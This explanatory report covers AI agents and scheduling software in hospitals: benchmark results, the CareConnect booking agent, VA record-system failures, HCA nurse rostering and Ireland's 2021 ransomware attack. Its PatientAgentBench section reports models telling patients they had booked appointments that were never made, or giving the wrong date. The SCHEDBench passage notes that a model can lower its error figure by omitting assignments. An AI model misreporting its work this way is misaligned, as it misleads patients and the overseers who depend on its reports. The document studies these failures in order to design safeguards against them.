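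GPT-5.4 failed almost everywhere here but succeeded for a whole year at Johns Hopkins, where the task was very different. Sharma and Sharma used the models' default settings, forbade any output except the schedule, and did not test extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They also gave the models each problem all at once, some with hundreds of constraints. The radiotherapy model added a few patients a day to a calendar that already worked, following instructions that experts had refined over 40 simulated days. I would guess that the small daily additions and the refined instructions explain much of the gap, but neither study tested this.

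The results also go out of date quickly. The GPT-5.5 version in the benchmark came out seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 version, and the share of valid schedules on one set of 80 one-week nurse rosters rose from 0% to 91%. On 69 longer rosters, it rose only from 57% to 64%, and almost no model solved the hardest of them. A hospital shouldn't treat any of these figures as a permanent limit, or assume that a model that can roster a ward for a week can roster it for a month.

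SCHEDBench is also relevant to the repeated instructions in the radiotherapy study. Sharma and Sharma shuffled the order of the constraints in 470 problems without changing their content. For five models, including GPT-5.4, the number of violations changed by more than random variation in the shuffling could explain. GPT-5.5 was barely affected. So for the weaker models, moving a rule to another paragraph could change whether the schedule satisfied it, and a manager who tidies up the instructions might cause such a change without realising.

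Sharma and Sharma apply a similar completeness rule in their benchmark. They measure violations per assignment, but a model can lower that figure by leaving assignments out, so they read it only alongside coverage, the share of required assignments that the model produced. Hospitals should likewise check an agent's coverage when they read a report that it made few scheduling errors.

One possible remedy is to have the model write a program that solves the problem, instead of writing the schedule itself. On the same 470 problems, this raised GPT-5.4's share of valid schedules from 8.5% to 39.6%, but most of the gain came from factory-style problems. Its success rate fell from 57% to 45% on the longer nurse rosters and stayed at zero on the one-week rosters. A solver that engineers wrote and tested beforehand, like the one at Johns Hopkins, is a much safer fallback than one the model writes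 on the day.

With failure rates like these, a validator will reject many schedules, and the hospital must decide what happens next. Rejecting a faulty schedule is better than using it, because the hospital then knows it has a problem, but the patients still have no appointments. Asking the model again may help if the request lists the broken rules. Repeating the identical request probably won't help if the model is set to give repeatable answers. After a small fixed number of attempts, the conventional method should take over.

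### CareConnect: rules that run before the model

The radiotherapy validator acts after the model has answered. Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, also apply fixed rules before the model answers. Their agent, CareConnect, lets patients book, move and cancel clinic appointments by text or voice. It runs on GPT-4o, which many later models have overtaken, so its design matters more here than its scores.

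When a patient sends a message, ordinary code first compares it with lists of phrases in English and Arabic. If the message matches an emergency pattern, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing, the patient immediately gets a prepared reply that directs them to emergency help. Requests for a diagnosis or advice about medicines get a prepared refusal. In these cases, the code does not pass the message to the model.

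This arrangement has an advantage that Hasan and colleagues don't mention. The rules don't use the model, so they can keep working when it is down, as long as the clinic's own server is running. A patient who reports chest pain during a model outage would still get the right reply.

But phrase lists can miss emergencies and raise false alarms. If a man writes that an elephant is sitting on his chest, his message might match nothing on the list. A woman who writes "I had chest pain last year and need my follow-up" might match the emergency pattern and never get her appointment. Under the completeness rule, her conversation should also put her on a clerk's list, so that she can still arrange her follow-up by phone after a false alarm.

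If a message passes these rules, the model can use eight tools, including ones to search for free slots and cancel appointments. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks that the required details are present, correctly formatted and consistent with information the system already has. Each slot's identifier is tied to a particular doctor, so the agent can't book one doctor's slot under another doctor's name. To move an appointment, the agent needs an identifier from the patient's own records, so it can't move one it has invented. To cancel one, it needs the patient's explicit confirmation.

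The agent can run at most ten cycles of reasoning and tool use per request, which prevents an endless loop. Hasan and colleagues don't describe what the patient is told when the agent reaches that limit, or who takes over. If the agent stops and nothing records that the request is still open, the patient is left in the same position as D on machine 1.

In tests, CareConnect completed 624 of 680 artificial scenarios (91.8%). Of the 56 failures, 21 involved conflicting wishes, such as a request for a particular doctor on a day when that doctor had no free slots, and the agent failed to negotiate an alternative within the permitted number of turns. A clerk with a list could have booked most of these patients by offering another day.

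Another 11 failures involved ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday. Hasan and colleagues report that their checks caught every faulty tool call before it changed the database. However, checks on format and identity can't reliably catch this kind of mistake, because a free slot on the wrong Friday is still a valid slot. Reading the full date back to the patient before booking would be a better protection.

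### Whether 96% can be a minimum

CareConnect handled 144 of 150 test scenarios correctly, giving it a safety score of 96.0%. The scenarios covered emergencies, requests for medical advice or a diagnosis, and attempts to take the agent outside its permitted tasks.

Hasan and colleagues don't describe the six failures. They state that the agent correctly escalated the emergencies and declined the requests for advice and diagnosis, which suggests that the six concerned the limits of its tasks. But they attribute the 56 failures overall to conflicting wishes, lost context, ambiguous dates and a few rare technical cases, and don't mention safety. The six could be trivial, or one could involve a patient with a suspected stroke who was offered an appointment next week. A hospital would need to read the six conversations to judge the system.

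Even with that information, a 96% success rate would be too low for minimum safe behaviour. A clinic that received 1,000 messages a year like those in the test could expect about 40 failures. A perfect score wouldn't be enough either, because 150 successes in 150 independent trials would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The test messages also came from the developers, who can't anticipate everything a frightened patient might type.

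Newer models do better, but they have the same problem. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, tested ten models as health assistants. Each model had 1,200 conversations with simulated patients and could use tools to book appointments, request prescriptions and contact a doctor. Two of the ten, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also scored all the conversations, using criteria that licensed clinicians had helped to refine. These judges were stricter than the clinicians on safety, so the real performance may be somewhat better than the pass rates below suggest, although a model acting as judge can also favour answers that resemble its own:

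| Model | Clinical safety | Carrying out tasks correctly | Judging urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 95% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 58% | 32% |

The weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment when it had not called the booking tool. The strongest models didn't do this, but some misreported bookings they had made. One agent repeatedly told the patient the appointment was on 2 July when the tool had booked 3 July. A validator that checks only the calendar would miss this error. The patient's confirmation should therefore come from the calendar entry, with ordinary code filling in the date.

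Judging urgency was the hardest task for almost every model. The models usually recognised obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient with a complicated history made a routine request, which they often carried out without asking any clinical questions. CareConnect's phrase lists would miss many of the same patients, because a routine request contains no alarming phrases to match. For a booking agent, the safer rule is that a clinician sets the urgency and the agent can't lower it.

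Among the strongest models, serious safety failures were rare, and nearly all were failures to give a crisis line number to a patient in a mental health crisis. Vatanparvar and colleagues raised pass rates to nearly 99% on every measure with better instructions, but they still argue that providing crisis resources should be a fixed, engineered behaviour that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. A clinic could do this by showing the emergency number and the crisis line on every screen of the booking service, whatever the patient types and whether or not the model replies.

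## Missed appointments at the US Department of Veterans Affairs: a failure that raised no alarm

A hospital can also lose track of a patient who already had an appointment. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, lost track of patients in two ways after it began replacing its record system in 2020. The new system came from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022 and now runs as Oracle Health. Neither case involved AI, but an agent that takes over follow-up work could lose track of patients in the same ways, with no error message to warn anyone.

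### A missed visit in Columbus

The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) reconstructed a case from Columbus, Ohio, in *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024). The patient was a young veteran with a history of depression, suicide attempts and inhalant use. In spring 2022, after about ten months out of treatment, the patient asked to resume mental health care and to discuss restarting medication. VA OIG counts the days from that request. The patient saw a psychologist on day 3 but missed a second visit booked for day 14.

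VA rules required staff to try four times to rebook a missed mental health visit, with three phone calls on separate days and a letter. This process relied on the software for a small but essential part.

| Step | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day contact | Staff call the patient | The psychologist and a clerk each left a voicemail, and the clerk sent a letter |
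| Recording the absence | The clerk marks the visit as a "no-show" | The clerk did so |
| Passing on the work | The software puts the patient in a request queue, the list that tells schedulers whom to call | The patient never appeared in the queue |
| Further contact | Schedulers call on two more days | Nobody called again about this visit |

On day 45, a clerk did call and write about a primary care visit that the patient had missed on day 16. On day 56, the patient died of an accidental inhalant overdose.

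On day 64, an administrator reported to Oracle that missed and cancelled visits were not reaching the queue. The administrator told VA OIG that staff usually reported such problems within a couple of days of noticing them. The delay came before anyone noticed the problem, because nothing had prompted anyone to look for it in the 50 days after the missed visit.

By day 100, new missed visits were reaching the queue again, but the software repair did not add the patients who had already been left out. The hospital's leaders received the list of those patients only on day 121, and they learned of the death during the review that followed.

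### What the Inspector General concluded about the death

In the title of its report, VA OIG states that the scheduling error and inadequate mental health care "contributed" to the death. Michael Missal, then the Inspector General, said the same on the office's podcast, *Veteran Oversight Now*. VA OIG is more cautious in its finding on the software, where it writes that the lack of contact "may have contributed" to the patient's disengagement from treatment and, ultimately, to the relapse and death.

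The cautious wording fits the evidence better. In 2021, staff spent months trying to reach the same patient by phone, by letter and once at home, mostly without success, so two more calls might also have gone unanswered. But in 2022 the patient had just asked for help, which may have made a call more likely to succeed.

There were also separate failings in care that a working queue would not have corrected. A nurse practitioner did not explore why the patient wanted medication again. The psychologist, who was not yet licensed and worked under supervision, did not thoroughly assess symptoms that VA OIG judged to meet the criteria for major depression. The supervisor did not recognise the risk either.

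One human mistake closely resembled the software fault. When staff remove a patient's flag for high suicide risk, they must send the patient supportive notes at least monthly for a year. In summer 2021, a coordinator emailed a colleague the names of patients due to receive the notes and left this patient out. The team found the omission only in February 2023, while preparing for an interview with VA OIG. The team now uses a dashboard that lists each patient for 12 months after the flag ends, so staff can check every month that everyone listed is getting the notes.

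### Orders in the "unknown queue"

The other loss began at the Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, the first VA hospital to adopt the full system. According to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), more than 11,000 medical orders failed to reach their destination between October 2020 and June 2021. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services, including follow-up appointments.

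A doctor placing an order had to choose a location from a menu, which included places that could not receive that type of order. If the doctor chose one of them, the new system accepted the order, showed it as successful and sent it to a list called the unknown queue. Hospital staff could not see this list directly. A Cerner employee had to send them a daily report, and VA staff could not generate one themselves until March 2022. The old record system had alerted doctors to invalid orders and prevented them from signing them.

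Patients exposed the problem by asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported it four days after the launch, and the next day Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 lost orders.

In 1,286 later assessments, VA clinicians identified 149 adverse events: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a follow-up within four weeks for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody booked it, and after six weeks the patient called a crisis line and went into hospital.

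The figure of 149 veterans harmed, often given in news reports, includes cases of minor harm, which VA defines as involving no injury and no extra care. But the "minor" label can understate how serious a case was. One patient in this category, who had uncontrolled diabetes, waited 14 months for a clinic appointment and by then had been newly diagnosed with kidney disease caused by diabetes. VA OIG does not attribute the kidney disease to the delay.

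### What the department and Oracle replied

Donald Remy, then Deputy Secretary, accepted the recommendations on the unknown queue but disputed much of the account. He called the queue a failsafe that caught undeliverable orders so staff could correct them, and said orders went unfilled mostly because of human error. He also argued that the radiology orders did not belong in the total because they came from walk-in patients. VA OIG kept them in because radiology staff had to deal with each one.

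Cerner and the department's programme office maintained that the queue was a function of the system, not a software error. Cerner supplied a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor told VA OIG they had not known about the queue before the launch. The programme office could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval.

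Remy had a point about the failsafe. The VA OIG agreed that the queue worked as designed, and hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest opposed removing it once they knew how to use it. But a failsafe that staff must check is not safe if they don't know it exists.

The two sides also disagreed about how many orders remained. In June 2022, a programme official told VA OIG that the average was 28, but VA OIG found 522 that morning. Remy's letter suggests that 28 was the average for Spokane alone, while VA OIG had counted six medical centres. A hospital that reports the length of a queue should say which sites the number covers.

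At Columbus, VA OIG found a routing fault separate from the unknown queue. Oracle recorded on day 135 that it had resolved the problem and reviewed all affected patients. The department accepted all five recommendations, and its staff reviewed 21,658 appointments. The department explained that the system creates a rescheduling request only if a processing option is set correctly for that type of appointment. A new appointment type with the wrong setting could bring the fault back.

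From May 2022, after the Columbus patient's missed visit, the department also required hospitals on the new system to make only two contact attempts instead of four. The official responsible told VA OIG that the software did not readily track attempts for each appointment, so the department reduced the number to "make this workable". The official's team had not consulted mental health leaders. A hospital may have to relax a rule when its software fails, but clinicians should decide whether the change is safe for patients.

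### Fixes and rollout in 2026

VA OIG's page on *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* lists all five Columbus recommendations as closed. The recommendation on monitoring the scheduling software closed in April 2025, and the one on contact attempts closed in May 2026.

The department paused most new launches in 2023 and resumed them in April 2026, according to Military Times' *After three-year hiatus, VA to resume rollout of new electronic medical records* (2026). By November, 13 more hospitals had joined, bringing the total to 19, and the department planned to add another 26 in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026). Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence said that staff now monitor order queues more closely and that the 2026 launches had produced no critical patient safety issues.

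That is the department's own assessment, and not everyone shares it. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports an allegation that Oracle laid off an employee for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. Some failures also produce no report, so an absence of reported problems proves little about them.

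In other areas, the department still lacks the numbers needed to detect lost requests. *VA watchdog finds nearly a million calls from vets seeking care* (Todd, 2026) describes an Inspector General's review of 15 medical facilities, 13 of which lacked key data. They had not tracked what happened to nearly 1 million of 2.1 million attempted calls from patients over a year. If an AI agent answered those phones and dropped some of the requests, managers would have no total number of requests to compare with the bookings.

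VA clinical staff already use AI chat tools. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the VA's Office of Inspector General found these tools lacked a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns of error. The tools do not manage appointments, but an agent that did would need both safeguards even more.

### Counting items in and items out

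Suppose a hospital gives an agent the job that failed in Columbus. Every Monday, the agent reads the previous week's missed visits, creates a follow-up task for each patient and reports that it has finished. One Monday, the clinic's calendar shows 200 missed visits and the schedulers' queue contains 197 new tasks. The calendar may have given the agent an incomplete list without returning an error, a kind of silent tool fault that researchers inject in later experiments.

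The difference is three, which gives a success rate of 98.5%, so a dashboard set to warn below 95% would show no warning. The alarm should therefore go off for any unexplained difference, however small.

Subtraction also can't name the missing patients, and it may give the wrong number. The hospital should match visits to tasks by appointment number. Suppose this shows that two of the 197 tasks are duplicates. Then only 195 visits have a task, and five do not. One of those five patients has already phoned and rebooked, which leaves four people whom nobody is going to call:

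lost = missed visits − visits with a task − visits already rebooked − visits closed by a clinician
= 200 − 195 − 1 − 0 = 4.

If the agent had created three more duplicates, both totals would have been 200, and subtracting one from the other would have shown no error. Matching applies the completeness rule from the radiotherapy example to work that arrives continuously.

As in that example, the list of expected items must come from a source other than the agent, in this case the calendar where staff record attendance. The count should also flag any past visit with no recorded outcome, since a no-show that nobody marked would otherwise be missing from both the expected list and the agent's records.

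A daily count is better than a weekly one when a delay could be dangerous. In Columbus, a count on day 15 would have identified the patient while schedulers still had time to make the remaining calls.

### Giving undeliverable work an owner

A holding queue stores items that the software can't deliver, instead of discarding them or reporting them as delivered. It should also warn the sender immediately, and a named person should empty it every day, with someone to cover absences. The unknown queue stored items but lacked these safeguards. VA eventually assigned one main person and two backups at each new hospital.

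The alarm should depend on the age of the oldest item in the queue as well as the number of items. A single psychiatric follow-up that has waited three weeks is an emergency, even though a queue of 28 orders from this morning may be normal.

This takes staff time. A leader at Spokane estimated that monitoring and managing the queue took 165 hours over about six months, a little under an hour a day. Reviewing and repairing the earlier backlog had taken roughly 1,000 hours. Daily checking seems to take much less time, though the volumes differed, so the two figures don't show exactly how much it saves. Another facility leader described burnout among staff from constant vigilance. It is better to prevent bad orders when they are entered, as the old system did.

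A holding queue also can't catch an item that the software never creates. If the wrong setting in Columbus meant that no rescheduling request existed, the queue would have been empty however well it was managed, and only a comparison with the calendar would have found the patient.

### Heartbeats and events that fail to happen

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. The follow-up agent might send one every minute, and a separate program might page a technician after three missed signals. This check would detect a crashed agent, but it would not have detected either VA fault, because the record system was running throughout.

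A test entry checks more of the process. Each morning, a separate program could add a missed visit for a fictitious patient and verify that a task reaches the schedulers within ten minutes. It should do this for every type of appointment, since at VA the relevant setting varied by type. Staff would need to mark test entries clearly and exclude them from the real count.

The hospital can also set an alarm that goes off when expected events don't happen. A clinic with 200 missed visits a week normally creates about 40 follow-up tasks each working day, so a day with none is almost certainly a fault. But this alarm can't detect three missing tasks. If patients miss visits independently, the weekly total varies by about √200, or 14, by chance, so a week with 197 tasks looks normal.

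For an individual patient, the expected event is the next call. A timer could start when the patient misses a visit and stop only when the patient rebooks, a clinician closes the case, or the record shows all the required calls and the letter. If the timer were still running after seven days, a supervisor would get the patient's name. Unlike the count, the timer would catch a task that reached the queue but was never worked on. It would require software that records each contact attempt under the right appointment, which VA's new system did not readily do.

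These checks can also fail silently. The daily count should therefore send a message even when it finds no missing patients, and a named person should expect that message by nine. If it doesn't arrive, that person compares the calendar with the queue by hand.

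## Nurse rosters at HCA Healthcare: staff as the fallback

Most of the safeguards described so far end with a person taking over, such as a clerk with a list or an on-call doctor with a pager. They work only if that person can do the job. Nurse rostering is a good test of this, because HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital company, has handed much of it to software and answers critics by pointing out that nursing leaders can overrule the result.

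### What Timpani does

HCA developed the software, called Timpani, with the data company Palantir. HCA describes it as an automated schedule generator, so it is simpler than a language-model agent, but it raises the same question of who takes over when it fails. Timpani forecasts 30 days ahead how many nurses a unit will need, then builds a roster. According to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), it takes in thousands of inputs, including nurses' preferences, skills and scheduling rules, and runs millions of scenarios to find the best roster for the unit.

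Timpani started at nine sites in 2023. By November 2026 more than 130 HCA hospitals were using it, according to company figures in El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026).

HCA has consistently said that a person approves the roster. In 2023 one of its directors told a Palantir conference that a manager reviews each generated schedule (Becker's Hospital Review, *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*). In August 2026 a spokesperson for an HCA hospital in North Carolina said that Timpani "does not independently make scheduling decisions" (Cardinal & Pine, *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC’s Mission Hospital*, 2026).

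### What the nurses allege

Many nurses describe something different. The most detailed accounts are in *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre. Others come from National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) covers the union's survey and a protest in December.

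| Claim | Who makes it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timpani gave nurses six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift badly short of staff | Nurses who spoke to AI Now | Interviews under pseudonyms |
| Nobody at a Missouri facility can change the roster, and staff can reach the team in Nashville that controls it only through the app | "Luke", a psychiatric nurse | One interview under a pseudonym |
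| Nurses are more likely to work shifts with too few staff or the wrong mix of skills | 256 nurses who use Timpani | Union survey |
| An emergency department in Sarasota starts shifts with fewer nurses and has gaps at busy times | Amanda Hollingshead, a nurse there | Named account at a union protest |
| A central office has replaced local managers in staffing decisions | National Nurses United | Union press release |
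| Nursing leaders can change or override rosters when patients need it | HCA | Company statement |
| Nurses get 98% of their shift preferences | HCA | Company figure |

Both sides agree that Timpani generates rosters and that many hospitals use it. The other claims are testimony or assertion, and neither HCA's statements nor the news reports include the rosters, incident reports or override records that an outsider would need to check them.

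The nurses' evidence is limited. AI Now held eight focus groups with 16 nurses in total, and later a workshop with about 60. All of them belonged to the union, and the researchers accept that they can't tell how common these experiences are. The union also has a stake in the dispute. It represents nurses at 20 HCA facilities and was starting contract talks at 18, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). Some of its supporters' claims are weaker than they sound. For example, a nurse whose hospital doesn't use Timpani told reporters in Asheville that it recommends "a skeleton crew".

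But HCA's figures don't disprove the allegations either. If HCA meets 98% of preferences, it still refuses 20,000 in every million, and a few nurses could receive most of the refusals. More importantly, a roster could give every nurse the days they wanted and still leave a ward short-staffed on Sunday night.

HCA could settle the dispute about overriding fairly easily by publishing how many rosters each hospital changed, who changed them and how long it took. Luke and HCA could both be right if a nursing director has permission to edit the roster but the nurse in charge at eight in the evening does not, or doesn't know whom to ask.

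### What a minimum safe roster contains

A hospital needs to know what every roster must provide before it can judge whether an override is needed. California has set part of this minimum by law since 2004. Its hospital regulations now allow at most five patients per nurse on a general medical or surgical ward, four in an emergency department and two in intensive care. The limits apply at all times. If four ward nurses are looking after 20 patients and one takes a break, the other three would have nearly seven patients each, so the hospital must provide cover.

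Ordinary code can easily check the ratios, so they are a useful hard constraint. However, they don't distinguish a nurse with 20 years' experience from a newly qualified one. California's regulations therefore also require hospitals to add staff when patients are sicker, and to assign nurses only to areas where they have shown current competence. Those duties depend on judgement, so a program can check them only if somebody first records that judgement as data.

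That work took about a year at the University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan, which has roughly 620 beds and 760 nurses. In *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital*, Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues (2025) describe building a rostering program with answer set programming, a method in which engineers write the rules in logic and a solver searches for a roster that satisfies them. They started with a standard set of rules for Japanese hospitals and asked the head nurses to correct it. Then, every four weeks, they generated a roster for the obstetrics and gynaecology wards, the head nurse pointed out anything unacceptable or unnatural-looking, and they revised the rules.

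Head nurses mentioned much of what they know only when they saw a roster that was wrong. The final rules keep certain pairs of nurses apart and put mentors on the same shifts as novices. In intensive care, most nurses may work six days in a row, but new recruits may work only five. Nabeshima and colleagues still consider their rules incomplete, so they let head nurses edit any roster by hand.

Yamanashi's program can check experience as well as headcount. Each nurse has a skill level, and the levels on a shift must add up to a minimum. Suppose a surgical ward has 20 patients at night and counts a senior nurse as 3 points, an intermediate nurse as 2 and a novice as 1. The ward wants at least four nurses, eight points and one senior nurse. Here are four possible nights:

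| Night | Nurses on duty | Headcount | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 senior, 2 intermediate, 1 novice | 4 | 8 | Meets the minimum |
| Tuesday | 1 intermediate, 3 novices | 4 | 5 | Too little experience |
| Wednesday | 2 seniors, 1 intermediate | 3 | 8 | Too few nurses |
| Thursday | 4 intermediate | 4 | 8 | No senior nurse |

On Tuesday the ward meets California's ratio, but three novices have only one colleague with more experience to turn to if a patient deteriorates. A check on headcount alone would pass this roster. A points total isn't enough either, because on Thursday four nurses of moderate experience reach eight points although none of them has led an emergency.

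Some Yamanashi wards have rules for both headcount and skill, but accept a shift that satisfies either one. All four nights above would pass. That may suit a ward where a few experienced nurses can safely do the work of more people, but a minimum safe roster has to satisfy both rules.

### When no roster satisfies the rules

Wards often can't satisfy all their rules, because nurses fall ill or go on training courses, or because head nurses ask for more staff than they have. Nabeshima and colleagues tested their program on 50 artificial problems modelled on the hospital's own. In 60% of them, no roster obeyed every hard constraint. When this happens, the program relaxes these constraints and looks for the roster that breaks them least.

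Somebody has to choose the priorities that determine what "least" means. In these tests, nurses' requests came first, then the rules on which shifts may follow each other, and then daily staffing. The program would therefore leave a shift one nurse short before it refused a request for a day off. Priorities vary between wards at Yamanashi, and a head nurse can correct the result, but a hospital that let such a program publish rosters unsupervised would be allowing it to go below minimum staffing to satisfy other priorities.

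The penalty also grows with the square of the shortage. A night that is two nurses short adds a penalty of 4, while two nights that are each one nurse short add 2 in total, so the program spreads the shortage across nights. This is sensible because two nurses alone with 20 patients are in serious trouble, but both nights that are one nurse short would still break California's ratio.

A ward can also meet the ratio by caring for fewer patients. With only three nurses, it can have no more than 15 patients, provided the hospital can move the other five or stop admissions early enough. A rostering program that controls only nurses can't do this, so while there is still time to act, it should tell a person with authority over beds that the shift falls below the minimum. The check also has to run again before each shift, because a forecast made 30 days earlier can't account for a nurse who phones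 in sick or for four extra patients.

### What a person needs in order to take over

Someone must have the authority to change the roster, and everyone on the ward must know who that is. *'I don't ever trust Epic to be correct'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives an example from Keck Medicine, a Californian hospital group. After nurses threatened to picket over new software that rates how much care patients need, Keck's leaders said in a memo that only a licensed registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours.

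Nurses who are allowed to override an AI system may still not do so. In August 2026 Black Book Research surveyed 202 US nurses, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* (2026). More than half said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. The survey was small and covered many kinds of AI, but it suggests that hospitals should check whether nurses would use an override as well as whether they have one.

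Time is harder to provide, because saving time is usually the reason for buying the software. HCA said in 2023 that Timpani had cut scheduling work from 10–20 hours a month to one hour. If that figure is for a single ward, a hospital with 20 wards would need an extra 180 to 380 hours of managers' time in a month without Timpani. By then the managers would have filled those hours with other work. Companies that run driverless cars face a similar problem when many cars need human help at once.

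A roster made weeks ahead gives the hospital some protection. If Timpani stops on the 3rd and the current roster runs to the 28th, staff can keep using that roster and fix individual gaps by phone. The roster is a safe state in the sense used earlier, and it expires on a known date. The hospital could plan to start the next roster by hand if the software is down for, say, five days, so that managers still have time to finish it.

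They would also need the current roster, each nurse's skills and contact details, approved leave, and the scheduling rules. HCA's head of product development for Timpani described building it as finding the "native — or human — knowledge" of staff and making it systematic. Once the software contains that knowledge, head nurses may stop passing it on to their successors. A printed list of the rules in plain English, with the reason for each, would let a new manager apply them during an outage. Hospitals should keep this list with their paper procedures for wider computer failures.

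### Whether the skill is still there

The strongest evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them comes from colonoscopy rather than nurse rostering. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

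The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

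However, the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so tiredness or haste could have contributed to the drop. The later detection rate with AI was about 25%, also below the earlier rate without it. Since AI has usually raised detection in randomised trials, the patients or working conditions may also have differed. The study makes skill loss plausible but doesn't establish that AI caused the drop.

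It also offers little evidence about beginners, since every doctor in it had learned without AI. The head of the Massachusetts Nurses Association claims in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) that newer clinicians lose more skill the earlier they start using AI, but offers no data. For rostering, the more basic worry is that a manager promoted after Timpani arrived may never have built a roster.

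The loss of skill could be less serious in rostering than in colonoscopy, because a manager can check a roster slowly and ask colleagues for help, which a doctor can't easily do during an examination. It could also be worse, because doctors examine patients every day, whereas a ward needs a new roster perhaps once a month, so managers never had much practice to begin with. Reviewing a finished roster doesn't give the same practice as making one. Yamanashi's head nurses come somewhat closer to making one, because they clear and rebuild the parts they dislike.

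A hospital could test its fallback twice a year by having each manager build the next roster by hand from the printed rules, without looking at the software's version, and then run the same validator on both. At HCA's old rate, this would take 20 to 40 hours a year per ward. The test could reveal problems, such as a manager needing a week to build the roster or a Tuesday night with three novices, while the software is still working.

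## The 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's health service: scheduling treatment without computers

In May 2021, Irish hospitals had to schedule patients by hand without notice or rehearsal. Criminals had broken into the computers of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. On 14 May they used ransomware, a program that locks files until the owner pays, to encrypt about 80% of its systems. The HSE switched off the rest to stop the damage from spreading. The attack was the largest known on a health service's computers, according to the US health department (HHS).

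A hospital that plans a fallback for an AI booking agent usually assumes that the calendar, the phones and the patient records will still work. In Ireland all three failed at once, though AI played no part in the failure.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The break-in began on 18 March, when an employee opened a spreadsheet attached to a fraudulent email, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the independent review that the HSE's board commissioned. On 31 March, antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use. The software was set to record threats without blocking them, much like the auditor in the discharge experiment.

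On 12 May, a hospital that had found suspicious activity asked the HSE about two internet addresses. Both belonged to the HSE's own servers, but HSE staff wrongly concluded that the activity had started at the hospital. The hospital reset 4,500 passwords and kept the ransomware off its network, but it still had to stop giving radiotherapy on 14 May, presumably because it relied on the national network that the HSE had shut down.

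The ransomware ran at about 01:00. Hospitals began reporting system failures at 02:50, and on a call at 05:10 the HSE's network specialists decided to cut every connection. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory and imaging systems, email and networked phones. That morning, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Emergency care continued, and staff carried handwritten test requests to the laboratory and typed them in there.

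### Appointments nobody could see

The fallback suggested earlier for a stalled model, keeping the existing bookings, works only if staff can read them. At one Irish hospital, staff could not open the appointment data and did not know how to process patients who arrived without their appointment letter. Elsewhere, a surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient due for surgery was, but the patient had already had the operation. Hospitals also lost access to contact details, waiting lists and records of missed visits, so they could not easily phone patients to rearrange bookings.

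The HSE had continuity plans, but PwC found that none covered losing every system for weeks. Maternity hospitals had planned for short outages of their electronic record, such as during an upgrade. Nobody had prepared a list of the clinical systems to restore first, so the technical teams could not begin with the most important ones.

Some services coped well because they relied less on computers. Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing of chemotherapy nationally, and most chemotherapy continued. PwC suggests that services with paper records were arguably the best prepared, though it treats this as a sign of how much modernisation the country still needs. Their experience is another reason for a hospital to keep the method an agent replaces in working order.

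### Rebuilding the list from patients' phone calls

Radiotherapy departments could not switch to paper. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole et al., 2022) describes the response from inside the departments. All five public centres stopped treatment, which interrupted the courses of 513 patients. The treatment machines were undamaged, but they cannot treat anyone without a plan from the department's information system. That system also held patients' names and phone numbers and the number of sessions each had received.

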